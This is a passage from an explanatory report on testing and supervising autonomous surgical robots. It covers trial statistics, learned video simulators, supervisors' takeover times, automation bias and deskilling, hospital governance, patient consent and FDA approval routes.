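Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With $\hat p=0.75$ and $n=4$, the interval is 30% to 95%. Leaving out the fourth run, which stopped before the policy moved anything, doesn't help much, because three successes in three runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%.

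Small tests are also poor at ranking policies. *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that a team needs about 356 runs of each policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a policy that leads by 18 points after 20 runs each still has more than a one-in-ten chance of being the worse one. Scoring how far each run got, not just whether it succeeded, can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. In one example, establishing a difference took 80 runs with pass-or-fail scores and 18 with graded scores. Graded scores are less helpful for safety, because a robot can make excellent progress on a task and still injure the patient.

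### Why hospital runs count for less

These formulas assume that the runs are independent, that the test cases resemble the later ones, and that the policy stays the same. *CORE-RL* (2026) arranges this in a simulator by drawing a new random starting state for each run and resetting everything in between. A hospital can't do that, so a badly calibrated camera can affect every patient that day, and staff who position the robot wrongly once may do it again.

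A standard correction shows how much this matters. If $n$ runs come in groups of $m$, and $\rho$ measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, the runs carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose ten hospitals each contribute 300 clean runs and $\rho$ is only 0.01. The 3,000 runs then count for about 750, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

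The mix of patients also matters. If 2% of patients have a particular bile duct variant, about 60 of 3,000 randomly chosen patients will have it. Even if none of those 60 runs fails, the failure rate in that group could still be almost 5%.

Changes to the robot weaken the evidence too. If a developer retrains the policy after 2,000 runs without a failure, those runs tested only the old policy. Even without retraining, the robot changes as its cables stretch and hospitals replace its cameras.

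A lack of reported harm is also weak evidence of safety if no one looked carefully for harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for problems and how long they followed patients. Yee and colleagues watched their rabbits for a week, but a damaged bile duct can narrow slowly and cause symptoms months later.

### When the surgeon helps the robot

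Wang and colleagues tested the same policy with and without a surgeon's help. Their robot does an assistant's job called suture following. In a running suture, one thread closes the wound in many stitches, and between stitches the assistant grasps the loose thread and pulls it out of the way.

In the controlled benchmark, a person held the thread still in a random direction, and the robot had to grasp it without help. Each policy made 20 attempts. The best, a vision-language-action model called π0, succeeded 15 times, and the weakest, ACT, succeeded ten times. But two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about one such comparison in five.

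Wang and colleagues then had π0 assist a surgeon who was stitching a silicone phantom. They ran five rounds of five stitches and counted a round as a success only if the surgeon never had to stop or present the thread again by hand. The robot succeeded at 23 of 25 stitches (92%) but in only three of the five rounds.

Both figures are accurate. If each stitch had an independent 92% chance of success, the robot would complete five in a row about 66% of the time and 20 in a row about 19% of the time. Both failures came on the fifth stitch, when the gripper approached well off target. This may be a coincidence, but if the last stitch is harder, perhaps because less thread is left, the stitches don't all have the same chance of success and the calculation is too simple.

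The surgeon could also nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper. Wang and colleagues consider this fair because surgeons make the same adjustments for human assistants, and some near misses in the benchmark would have been usable in practice. This is a good argument about usefulness, but the 92% is hard to interpret as evidence of the robot's accuracy, because a robot that missed by 3 millimetres every time could score as well as one that never missed. The intervals for the two tests also overlap (51% to 91% for the benchmark and 74% to 99% for the stitches), so the surgeon's help may not explain the whole difference.

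A team can separate the robot's contribution from the surgeon's by recording the gripper's position before the surgeon reacts and counting every adjustment. Otherwise the robot's errors may appear only when it works with someone busier or less skilled. The same problem can arise if a robot is supervised more closely in a study than in later use. Albert reported in CAP Today that a Mayo Clinic study of Aletta would probably have one supervisor for each device, whereas the FDA allows one person to oversee three.

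The study had no human baseline, because nobody had measured how often a human assistant misses the thread. The tests also could not show whether the robot pulls too hard, because silicone doesn't respond to tension the way tissue does.

### Testing a policy inside generated video

In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) tested surgical policies in a learned simulator. The simulator is Cosmos, NVIDIA's general video-generating model, trained further on recordings from a da Vinci research robot. A test starts with one real endoscope frame. The policy chooses a series of movements, and the simulator generates the next 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds of video. The policy then responds to the last of those frames, and the loop repeats until time runs out.

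The team compared six policies, made up of three designs that were each tested after half and full training. On the real robot, each policy attempted each of four suture-pad tasks ten times, for a total of 240 runs. The simulator started from the first frame of each real run and generated three versions of what followed, for a total of 720 simulated runs. Two people judged whether the generated videos showed success. The team also trained a network to judge the videos, and it agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other.

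The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 with human judges and 0.76 with the network, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Squaring 0.72 gives 0.52, so the simulated results account for about half of the variation in the real ones. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the real tests, which even a perfect simulator would not match exactly. *RoboLab* (2026) puts the uncertainty of a ten-run success rate at about 30 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 50%.

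The simulator also overestimated success by an average of 14 percentage points. In some videos, a needle snapped into a gripper that was not lined up with it. Less often, a needle fell out of a perfect grasp. When the team trained the simulator only on successful recordings, the overestimate grew to 32.5 points. This supports including failures in shared datasets.

Correlation doesn't detect this kind of error, because adding 14 points to every simulated result would leave the correlation unchanged. The simulator is therefore better for choosing between policies than for predicting how often one will fail. For passing a needle between grippers, though, the correlation was only 0.47.

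On pig gallbladders, a single-camera version of SRT-H succeeded in seven of nine real runs and eight of nine simulated ones. Zbinden and colleagues call this result preliminary. With so few runs, the similar totals are weak evidence that simulated and real success rates agree.

A newer simulator is faster but not more accurate. In *NVIDIA Cosmos-H-Dreams*, Gamazo Tejero, Zbinden and colleagues (2026) adapted the simulator trained on Open-H-Embodiment so that people and policies can control it in real time. Its overall correlation with the real robot was 0.70, and it underestimated success by 12 points. For needle handover and knot tying, the correlations were negative (−0.39 and −0.24), so policies that did better in the simulator tended to do worse on the robot. The generated thread often had the wrong shape where it crossed over itself. Gamazo Tejero and colleagues conclude that their system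 cannot yet replace the slower simulator for fine two-handed work.

Results outside surgery are more encouraging. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 across eight general-purpose robot policies, and better agreement with a wider range of tasks and settings. *DreamTrue* (2026) addresses the tendency to show success after a failed grasp. Its training method reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points, measured against a conventional simulator rather than a real robot.

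### Can simulated runs replace clinical ones?

A simulator might complete 3,000 runs overnight without a failure. Those runs could indicate that the failure rate in the simulator is below 0.1%, but an average error of 14 percentage points is 140 times that limit.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) frames the problem as finding an interval that very probably contains the robot's real performance. One way to do this is to run some cases both in the simulator and on the robot, then use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated runs:

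$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-s_i)$$

Here $s$ is a simulated outcome and $y$ a real one, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The first sum covers $N$ simulated runs and the second covers $n$ matched pairs. If the policy succeeds in 90% of simulated runs, and its success rate in the matched pairs is 14 points lower in reality than in simulation, the estimate is 76%. When the simulator predicts individual runs well, a modest number of real runs is enough for a precise estimate.

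This works much less well for rare injuries. If a robot injures one real patient in 1,000 in a way that the simulator cannot reproduce, there is a 90% chance that 100 matched pairs will contain no such injury, in which case the correction will miss it. Simulated runs can rule out bad policies and expose some dangerous situations before anyone gets hurt, but they cannot replace clinical runs as evidence that serious injuries are rare.

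### Safer than whom?

How much testing a robot needs depends partly on the care patients would otherwise get. Kim and colleagues compared SRT-H with one expert surgeon, but most patients wouldn't be operated on by that surgeon. Triantafyllou and colleagues give bile duct injury rates for keyhole gallbladder surgery. For each rate, the table lists how many operations a robot would need to complete without such an injury to show with 95% confidence that its own rate is lower.

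| Comparator | Injury rate | Injury-free operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surgery, higher estimate | 0.7% | 427 |
| Ordinary surgery, lower estimate | 0.3% | 998 |
| Surgeons who achieve the critical view of safety | 0.09% | 3,328 |

These comparisons are fair only if the robot's cases are as difficult as the surgeons'. A trial that randomly assigns patients to a robot or a surgeon deals with this, but it has to be large. It would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a robot had doubled the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

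Aletta had an easier comparison because failed blood draws are common. Clinical Trials Arena reports that Vitestro designed one trial phase to show non-inferiority, meaning that the robot is not worse than the usual method by more than a margin fixed in advance. Vitestro says staff succeed at the first attempt in 93% to 97% of draws, according to Medical Device Network. A later study of 1,633 patients found a 94.5% success rate for the robot "when a suitable vein was identified", according to CLP Magazine. If the robot found no suitable vein in one patient in ten, it would draw blood at the first attempt from only about 85% of all patients. The comparison with staff is fair only if their figure also excludes such patients.

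Even a small trial can be informative when the alternative is bad enough. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, researchers can be 90% confident that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%.

Choosing what to compare a robot with is hardest in stroke treatment, because most eligible Americans never receive a thrombectomy. For a patient who cannot reach a specialist in time, the robot should be compared with treatment without thrombectomy, and it might help even if it is clearly worse than an expert. For a patient who could be transferred, it should be compared with a later operation by a specialist. ARPA-H's estimate of the harm from delay implies that an hour's transfer adds about 234 days of disability. A specialist operating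 the robot remotely might avoid that delay, so a trial should include teleoperation where it is available. A robot that passes these tests in a remote hospital could still be the wrong choice in a city where a thrombectomy surgeon is on call.

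## Can hospital staff supervise the robot and intervene in time?

The safety of a supervised robot depends partly on the supervisor, and in most of the tests described so far, an attentive expert was close by. During the rabbit operations, for example, a surgeon could take back control of the instruments at any moment. Hospital staff will have other work, and some may watch several robots at once or sit in another building. They can prevent an injury only if they react before the robot does something they cannot reverse.

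### Four ways to supervise

| Arrangement | What the supervisor sees | What the supervisor decides | What the supervisor can still undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each step | The proposed step, ideally with its target marked on the image | Whether the robot may begin | The plan, until approval; after that, only damage a surgeon can repair |
| Continuous watching with a veto | The live procedure | When to stop the robot or take over | A movement that has not yet damaged tissue |
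| Supervision on request by the robot | An alarm, then the situation at that moment | How to solve the problem the robot reported | Little of what happened before the alarm |
| One remote supervisor for several robots | Several video feeds or status displays | Which robot to deal with first, and how | Less again, because of waiting time and network delay |

Staff already supervise medical robots in different ways. A surgeon using the TSolution One approves the bone-milling plan and then watches the robot carry it out. One person may respond to alerts from up to three Aletta blood-drawing robots.

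Approval of each step suits irreversible actions, such as cutting a duct, because the surgeon can study the anatomy while nothing is moving. However, waiting for approval slows the work. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* tested several ways of sharing the work of closing valves between a person and a robot. The fully automated robot took 104.7 seconds on average, compared with 174 seconds when a person set its waypoints and 236.4 seconds under ordinary teleoperation. It also failed to reach its goal more often than the slower arrangements.

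A surgeon who has to approve each of a robot's choices may also start approving them out of habit, without examining them closely. SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut ducts on pig gallbladders, chose the wrong next task about 3% of the time, so a surgeon approving its choices would see about 32 good proposals for every bad one.

If staff watch the robot continuously, it can work at its own pace, but people are poor at watching for rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked observers to watch a pointer that moved like a clock hand and to look for occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Supervising a robot that seldom fails is much the same task.

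Staff can avoid this boredom if the robot calls them only when it needs help. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, a paper led from King's College London, describes future robots that would defer to the surgeon when their uncertainty is high. This works only if the robot detects its own difficulty, and a learned policy can misidentify an unfamiliar duct with high confidence. Even if the robot raises an alarm in nine out of ten dangerous situations, the supervisor has no chance to help in the tenth.

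When one person supervises several robots, a robot that needs help may have to wait while the supervisor deals with another. Suppose, for illustration, that each robot needs attention 5% of the time and that their problems are independent. When one of three robots needs help, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the other two needs it too ($1-0.95^2$). With ten robots, the chance is 37%. Problems are often not independent, since a network fault or a faulty software update could stop all the robots at once.

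The task determines whether a queue for help matters. *Evolving surgical teams* proposes that the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, coordinate a fleet of transport robots. These robots can usually wait a few minutes for help, but a patient with a catheter in a brain artery cannot wait that long.

### From noticing a problem to taking the controls

An intervention has four parts. The supervisor notices that something is wrong, works out what the robot is doing, decides whether to intervene, and takes the controls. While this happens, an instrument moving at speed $v$ travels

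$$d=v\,(t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{understand}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}})$$

Suppose a supervisor takes 0.5 seconds to notice a problem, 0.4 to understand it, 0.2 to decide what to do and 0.4 to reach the controls (these times are invented). In those 1.5 seconds, an instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second travels 15 millimetres. The arms in the rabbit study took 85 milliseconds to begin responding to a command, which would add almost a millimetre.

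A supervisor has to respond within the time available before harm occurs, which researchers call the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews response times and time budgets together for cars. If a robot's instrument is 7 millimetres from an artery and moving towards it at 10 millimetres per second, the budget is 0.7 seconds, so a supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds is too late. To leave enough time, the robot would have to approach at less than 4.7 millimetres per second, and more slowly still to allow for its own delay.

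Slowing the robot down is one of the simplest ways to make supervision work, and the SRT-H team ran its robot slowly for this reason. Slowing down helps much less once an instrument is in place, because scissors around a duct need to move only a few millimetres to cut it. The surgeon therefore has to decide whether to stop the cut before the blades start to close.

Stopping a robot is also quicker than taking over from it. A surgeon can release a pedal knowing only that something looks wrong, but to continue the operation, the surgeon must also know where each instrument is, what it is holding and how far the procedure has got. If the robot has torn an artery, stopping it within half a second does little to help the patient unless someone is ready to clamp the artery.

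### Measured takeovers

Few studies have directly measured surgeons taking over from an autonomous robot, and the rabbit study was not designed to measure reaction times. The closest measurements come from studies of remote operation, mobile robots and cars.

The surgical evidence concerns network delay. In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery* (2009), operators repeated a short task with a neurosurgical robot, some with an artificial delay. The table gives the average time in seconds.

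| Delay | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 82 | 63.5 |
| 100 ms | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| 300 ms | 73 | 80 | 66 |
| 500 ms | 96 | 87 | 82 |
| 700 ms | 157 | 99 | 107 |

Operators were still learning the task in the first two sessions without a delay, and their average time later settled at about 62 seconds. A delay of 100 milliseconds made no visible difference, but at 700 milliseconds operators in the first session took about two and a half times as long as that average. Each average without a delay comes from only four measurements, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The learning effect is more worrying for remote supervision, because a person who takes over once every few months would have to control a delayed robot in an emergency without recent practice.

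Research on mobile robots offers some evidence about when people intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), participants watched a robot navigate four scenarios, each with a predefined point of failure. Novices stepped in earlier than intermediate or experienced users, and their timing varied less. Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as the robot getting stuck near a wall. More experienced users waited until closer to the failure because they knew the robot sometimes solved such problems by itself.

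Waiting for a robot to correct itself is sensible when the worst outcome is a stalled robot. But a surgeon who has watched a robot recover from ten missed grasps might also wait through the eleventh, when the gripper is closing on the wrong tube. Experience with the robot could then encourage the surgeon to wait, even as experience with the operation helps them recognise the danger. The scenario affected when people intervened more than their expertise did, so a hospital cannot assume that someone who intervenes well in one situation will do so in another.

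People also take control when they are confused. In *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021), 20 people operated a care robot that offered a high and a low level of automation. Twelve switched to the low level, nine of them during the more complex task. Their reasons included being unsure what the robot was doing and finding that it did not behave as expected. Six switched back after resolving the problem. Taking over was also risky. Three participants hit walls or furniture at the low level in the simple task, and four had a collision in the complex one.

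The clearest timings of human takeover come from automated cars. *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) measured an average takeover time of about 8 seconds on each of two tasks with a baseline method. An interface that guided drivers through touch reduced this to 4.4 seconds. A surgical instrument moving at 10 millimetres per second would travel about 80 millimetres in 8 seconds and 44 millimetres in 4.4 seconds.

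That comparison exaggerates the danger for a surgeon who is already watching with a foot on a pedal, but it is closer to the position of a supervisor who has been doing something else. A University of Southampton article, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), reports that the time drivers took to resume control in a simulator varied widely, and advises designers to plan for the range. The published experiment, by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, found times from about 2 to about 26 seconds. If a robot allowed only for the average response time, a large share of supervisors would be too slow.

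Researchers could run a better surgical experiment with existing equipment. In *Effects of communication delay in the dual cockpit remote robotic surgery system*, eight experienced surgeons each supervised a trainee who operated on a pig through a surgical robot, with communication delays of up to 200 milliseconds. Researchers could replace the trainee with an autonomous policy, introduce errors without warning and time the surgeon's response. They should also vary the order of the delays, because all eight pairs in the pig study went from the shortest delay to the longest, and practice could have hidden some of the harm from delay.

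### Over-reliance and loss of skill

A supervisor may have enough time to intervene and still accept the robot's mistake. The best evidence comes from software that gives advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and 46% for very experienced ones.

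Experience helped, but the experts still made many errors by following the software. They also had a still image and time to think, whereas a surgeon watching a robot would have to reject a wrong choice while the instrument was moving.

Sometimes staff miss an error because it is hard to see, not because they trust the robot too much. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier experiments on registration, the step that matches a patient's scan to the patient's position. If the match is bad, a spine robot can drill precisely in the wrong place. People who checked the match on a display could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to be relied on. A later study of pelvic images had similar results. Software is not a dependable replacement for human checks,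 since one automatic check failed in more than 6% of cases even within the application it was built for.

*Evolving surgical teams* cites research in which people and AI working together outperformed people alone but did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Their results were poorest in decision-making tasks. A supervised robot may therefore improve on ordinary care but perform slightly worse than a good robot would alone, for example if the surgeon interrupts safe movements. A trial of a supervised robot has to count unnecessary interventions as well as missed ones.

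#### The colonoscopy study

People who rely on automation for months or years may also lose the skill they need to take over. The most discussed medical evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues. It concerns software that marks possible growths on the video during a bowel examination. The doctor moves the endoscope, and no robot is involved.

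Four centres in Poland introduced the software at the end of 2021. In the three months before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without the software, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

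In a comment published with the study, Omer Ahmad of University College London treated the result as the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling from AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London was more cautious, noting that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience would lose their skill in three months.

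Another figure in the study supports the cautious reading. After the software was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations in which they used it, also below the earlier 28.4%. Such software usually increases detection, so either the doctors' own searching had become much worse, or the patients or working conditions had changed as well. After the introduction, the centres decided by date which examinations would use the software, but patients were not randomised between the earlier and later periods. The study is a good reason to measure loss of skill in surgery, though it doesn't establish how large the loss would be.

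Surgeons may be at greater risk of losing their skills than the doctors in Poland, who still handled the endoscope at every examination, because a surgeon who supervises a robot does not practise the movements at all. If a robot operated on 190 of a surgeon's 200 gallbladder patients a year, the surgeon would do only ten operations by hand, probably the hardest, and might have to take over in others after something had gone wrong. Trainees would have even less experience to fall back on. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon interviewed for *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), described teaching the basic skills as a major concern for training programmes.

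The need for a person who can take over limits how far autonomy can relieve a shortage of specialists. A general doctor in a rural hospital could watch a stroke robot and stop it, but could not finish a thrombectomy by hand. A remote specialist could help only if the robot and the connection still worked. If either had failed, the patient would have to be transferred partway through the procedure.

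### Displays, confidence and rehearsal

Supervisors could respond sooner if they knew what the robot was about to do. *Autonomous task planning and situation awareness in robotic surgery* (Ginesi, Meli and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that can show a human supervisor the reason for each step because it plans with explicit logical rules, which a learned policy lacks. A separate module identifies and explains failures. The team tested the system on peg-and-ring exercises, in which the robot moves rings between pegs.

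A screen could show SRT-H's plain-English instructions, such as "place second clip on left tube", before the arm moves. The surgeon would know which step was coming, but not whether the robot was about to clip the correct tube. An outline of the target on the live image would make it easier to notice if the robot was aiming at the wrong one.

The robot could also show its predicted path. Cho and colleagues list movement previews among the methods for supervising bone and brain surgery, where the robot can often compute the full path in advance. A preview is less dependable when the robot uses a learned policy. The rabbit robot predicted 16 steps, or 3.2 seconds of movement, but carried out only the first 0.6 seconds before predicting again. A preview of the full 3.2 seconds would leave time for a 1.5-second response, but the robot might change course after the surgeon had accepted the path.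 Designers could make the robot keep to an approved path during dangerous parts of the operation and stop if the tissue moves, but this would interrupt the surgeon more often.

A confidence display could direct the surgeon's attention to the riskiest moments. Cho and colleagues describe one that shows how far the surgeon can trust the match between scan and patient in each part of the surgical field. This is more helpful than one overall score, because a match can be accurate at the edge of a tumour and poor near a blood vessel. But a display that shows high confidence in an unfamiliar situation could make the surgeon slower to intervene than having no display. Developers should test confidence displays on cases in which the robot is wrong but the display shows high confidence.

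Handovers need separate practice. A checklist that covered the arms' joints as well as the instruments' positions might have prevented the failed handover in the fourth rabbit run. For a handover back to the surgeon, the team could rehearse who holds the bleeding vessel, who removes the arms and which instruments must stay closed. Some drills should come without warning, because staff who expect a failure will respond faster than they would in an ordinary operation.

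### What hospitals and professional bodies have proposed

The Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES) and the American College of Surgeons have published views on these questions. The SAGES white paper, by Guzman and colleagues, is a draft that still contains reviewers' comments. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026), published by the College, gives one surgeon's opinion, not College policy.

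Hospitals can already use *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. The guidance covers AI tools in general, not robots specifically. Coalition for Health AI (2025) announced its release on 17 September 2025.

| Document | Status | Training | Patient information and consent | Stopping or suspending use |
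|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman and colleagues (SAGES) | Draft proposal | Mandatory training and competency checks | No proposal | Automatic shutdown triggers for high-risk systems |
| Jacobs (American College of Surgeons) | Personal opinion | Standards comparable to aviation's | Who or what operates, the risks, and who is accountable | No proposal |
| *Evolving surgical teams* (King's College London) | Academic proposal | Simulation for whole teams; upkeep of manual skills | Tiered consent that patients can change | Surgeon supervises and intervenes |
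| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Published, voluntary guidance | Training for each role | Notice when AI directly affects care; consent where relevant | Reporting of problems, but no named person who may suspend use |

The Joint Commission has since added a certification programme, also voluntary. According to 24x7, it assesses how a hospital governs and monitors AI but does not certify individual products. Patients therefore cannot rely on the certificate as evidence that a particular robot is safe. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate.

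#### Training and credentials

All four documents support preparing staff better, but none sets a standard for who may supervise an autonomous robot. Hospitals normally decide this through credentialing, in which they check a clinician's qualifications and grant permission for particular procedures. *Evolving surgical teams* notes that programmes for today's surgical robots include credentialing for specific platforms. Those programmes mostly prepare surgeons to control the robot themselves, and a surgeon who does that well may still be slow to notice another operator's error.

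Guzman and colleagues come closest to setting a requirement, calling for mandatory training for high-risk systems and evidence that a new device doesn't add to the surgeon's mental workload. Their draft leaves blank the number of procedures a trial needs and the deadline for staff to report a critical incident. Its examples of high-risk systems include Versius, which a surgeon steers, so the category does not treat supervising a robot that moves by itself as a separate problem.

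The evidence on reaction times and skill suggests two additions. A hospital could test whether candidates catch staged errors in time, including errors that follow a long run of faultless work. It could also require each supervising surgeon to keep doing a minimum number of operations by hand, and track the results. The colonoscopy study is a model for this second measure because it examined what doctors did without the software.

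*Evolving surgical teams* recommends simulation with the entire team. The evidence supports this more than individual console practice, because several people have to act during a handover. The paper also predicts new jobs, such as coordinators of autonomy during surgery. A coordinator could watch the robot's status while the surgeon watches the patient, but only if the team has agreed beforehand which of them gives the order to stop.

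#### Local testing

The Joint Commission guidance recommends that hospitals ask suppliers how they tested a tool and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents local patients. The more directly a tool affects decisions about care, the more closely the hospital should monitor it after installation. By that standard, an autonomous surgical robot would need the closest monitoring.

Local testing can reveal a camera that doesn't suit the policy or an operating room where the supervisor cannot see the screen. One hospital will perform too few procedures to show that serious injuries are rare, since even 50 procedures without one would be compatible with a rate of 5.8%. Hospitals therefore need to combine their results. The guidance encourages voluntary, confidential reporting to an independent organisation, which could collect reports of near misses from many sites. A useful report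 would include the time from the first visible sign of trouble to the supervisor's response, because injury counts alone will accumulate too slowly.

Local tests should also use the staffing the hospital plans to have afterwards. The FDA's conditions for supervising Aletta, which already apply in the United States, are more specific about staffing than any of the four documents.

#### Authority to suspend use

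A hospital has to decide who can stop the robot during a procedure and who can withdraw it from use until a problem has been investigated. The surgeon is the obvious person to take over an operation, but a nurse or anaesthetist may be the first to notice that something is wrong. *Evolving surgical teams* acknowledges that surgeons who see themselves as the sole decision-maker can cause disasters by ignoring colleagues' concerns. Yet it also recommends restricting voice commands to privileged users and giving operational information mainly to the core decision-makers.

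A clear chain of command is useful when two people would otherwise give the robot conflicting orders, but it is a poor reason to prevent a nurse from stopping the robot. A hospital could let anyone in the room pause it and let the surgeon decide whether to resume, provided the pause keeps clamps closed and the power on.

If one of Guzman and colleagues' automatic shutdown triggers fires because of a pattern across many hospitals, it should block the next procedure but let the current one reach a safe point. Someone also needs the authority to take the robot out of service before any threshold is reached. The Joint Commission guidance provides for reports to hospital leaders and suppliers, but a report does not itself stop the robot from being used. A hospital could give this authority to a named person on each shift who is not responsible for keeping the operating schedule full. Congdon describes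 a related worry that hospitals might standardise autonomous surgery to treat more patients and leave surgeons less room for their own judgment.

### What patients should be told

Patients seem to expect more supervision than some of these arrangements provide. In interviews for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, all participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot performed the surgical actions. They wanted to know who would carry out each part of the operation, and they raised the possibility of surgeons relying too much on the robot. A remote supervisor with several patients would not meet these expectations, so a hospital should not describe that arrangement merely as "under a surgeon's supervision".

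Jacobs answers part of this concern by saying that patients must understand who or what performs the operation, the expected outcome and who is accountable if something goes wrong. But an explanation can easily mislead patients. Jacobs writes that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders autonomously. He doesn't mention that they worked on pig tissue outside the body and did only the clipping and cutting. A patient who heard the same account before surgery could reasonably believe that the method had already been used on people.

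The evidence on takeovers suggests that a patient would also want to know where the supervisor will be, how many other robots that person will watch, and whether someone present can finish the procedure by hand. The hospital should say how many earlier cases there have been and how often people had to take over.

*Evolving surgical teams* proposes tiered consent, which separates consent to treatment from consent to the reuse of data. A patient could agree to an operation with AI assistance but refuse to let the recording be used to train later systems, and could change their decision about the data during care. The paper also warns against overwhelming patients with technical detail. Jazini, the spine surgeon, shows his patients examples of robotic surgery and discusses the benefits and risks with them before they decide.

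These are proposals and individual practice. The Joint Commission guidance has the widest reach of the four documents, but it recommends consent only "where and when relevant" and doesn't define when that is. Consent seems relevant to any planned operation in which an autonomous robot cuts tissue. It is harder to get in an emergency. A person having a stroke may be unable to speak or follow an explanation, and could lose more brain tissue while staff look for a relative. Hospitals that want to use stroke robots will have to decide beforehand when doctors may proceed without consent, and whether they must first offer the patient a transfer to a human specialist if there is time.

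## What do regulators require before approval?

A regulator decides whether a company may sell a robot, and for which procedures, before a hospital decides how to staff it. In the United States, the FDA reviews medical robots as devices and has no separate route for autonomous ones. Guzman and colleagues argue in a draft white paper for SAGES (2025) that the current device classes suit products with fixed functions, not instruments that combine hardware with artificial intelligence.

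### Three routes to the American market

The FDA places devices in three classes by risk. A new type of device starts in class III, the highest-risk class, unless the agency decides otherwise. The evidence a company needs depends largely on which of three routes it can use.

| Route | What the company has to show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | The device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market | Medtronic's Hugo surgical robot, extended to general surgery in November 2026 |
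| De Novo | No equivalent device exists, but the risk is low or moderate and specific requirements can control it | Johnson & Johnson's Ottava surgical robot, July 2026 |
| Premarket approval | The device's own evidence, usually including clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective | Automated external defibrillators, which analyse the heart's rhythm to determine whether it needs a shock |

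The dates for Hugo and Ottava come from VietTimes' *7 robot y tế đang thay đổi bệnh viện*. A surgeon steers both robots.

A 510(k) compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. This comparison requires little or no testing in people, according to an article on electrosurgical devices from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The da Vinci reached the market as the equivalent of ordinary keyhole instruments. FDAnews' *FDA Workshop Examines RASD Challenges, Opportunities* described concern in 2015 about finding suitable devices to compare newer robots with.

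Suppose a company takes a robot that surgeons steer and adds a learned policy that clips the cystic duct. The intended use, removing gallbladders, could stay the same, but the FDA would have to ask how often the policy picks the wrong duct, what it does with anatomy missing from its training data, and whether the surgeon can stop it in time. These questions don't arise for the older robot, because the surgeon picks the duct. The company also couldn't cite the da Vinci surgical robot for the intended use and an insulin pump for the automatic control, because FDA guidance from 2014 rules out such "split predicates".

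Autonomous robots can sometimes still use the 510(k) route. The three level 3 robots in Lee and colleagues' review, including the bone-milling TSolution One, all obtained clearance. A company with a new bone-milling robot can therefore look for a predicate among machines that already cut by themselves, but there is no such predecessor for a learned policy for soft tissue.

That company could try De Novo. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type with special controls, requirements that every later device of that type must meet. AquaBeam, the waterjet robot, first entered the American market this way in 2017. FDA's *DEN230025* (2024) granted a De Novo request for an abdominal surgery robot from Virtual Incision. Its special controls include a training programme for users, tests showing that people can operate the robot safely wherever hospitals will use it, and labelling that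 reports the clinical results and adverse events. For an autonomous robot, the FDA could add a limit on takeover time or a minimum number of test cases with unusual anatomy.

Other companies can then use the new device as their predicate, so if the FDA accepts thin evidence for the first autonomous robot of a given type, competitors may also need only thin evidence. Small increases in independence could also add up over successive robots if no single change from the predicate seems large enough to raise a different question.

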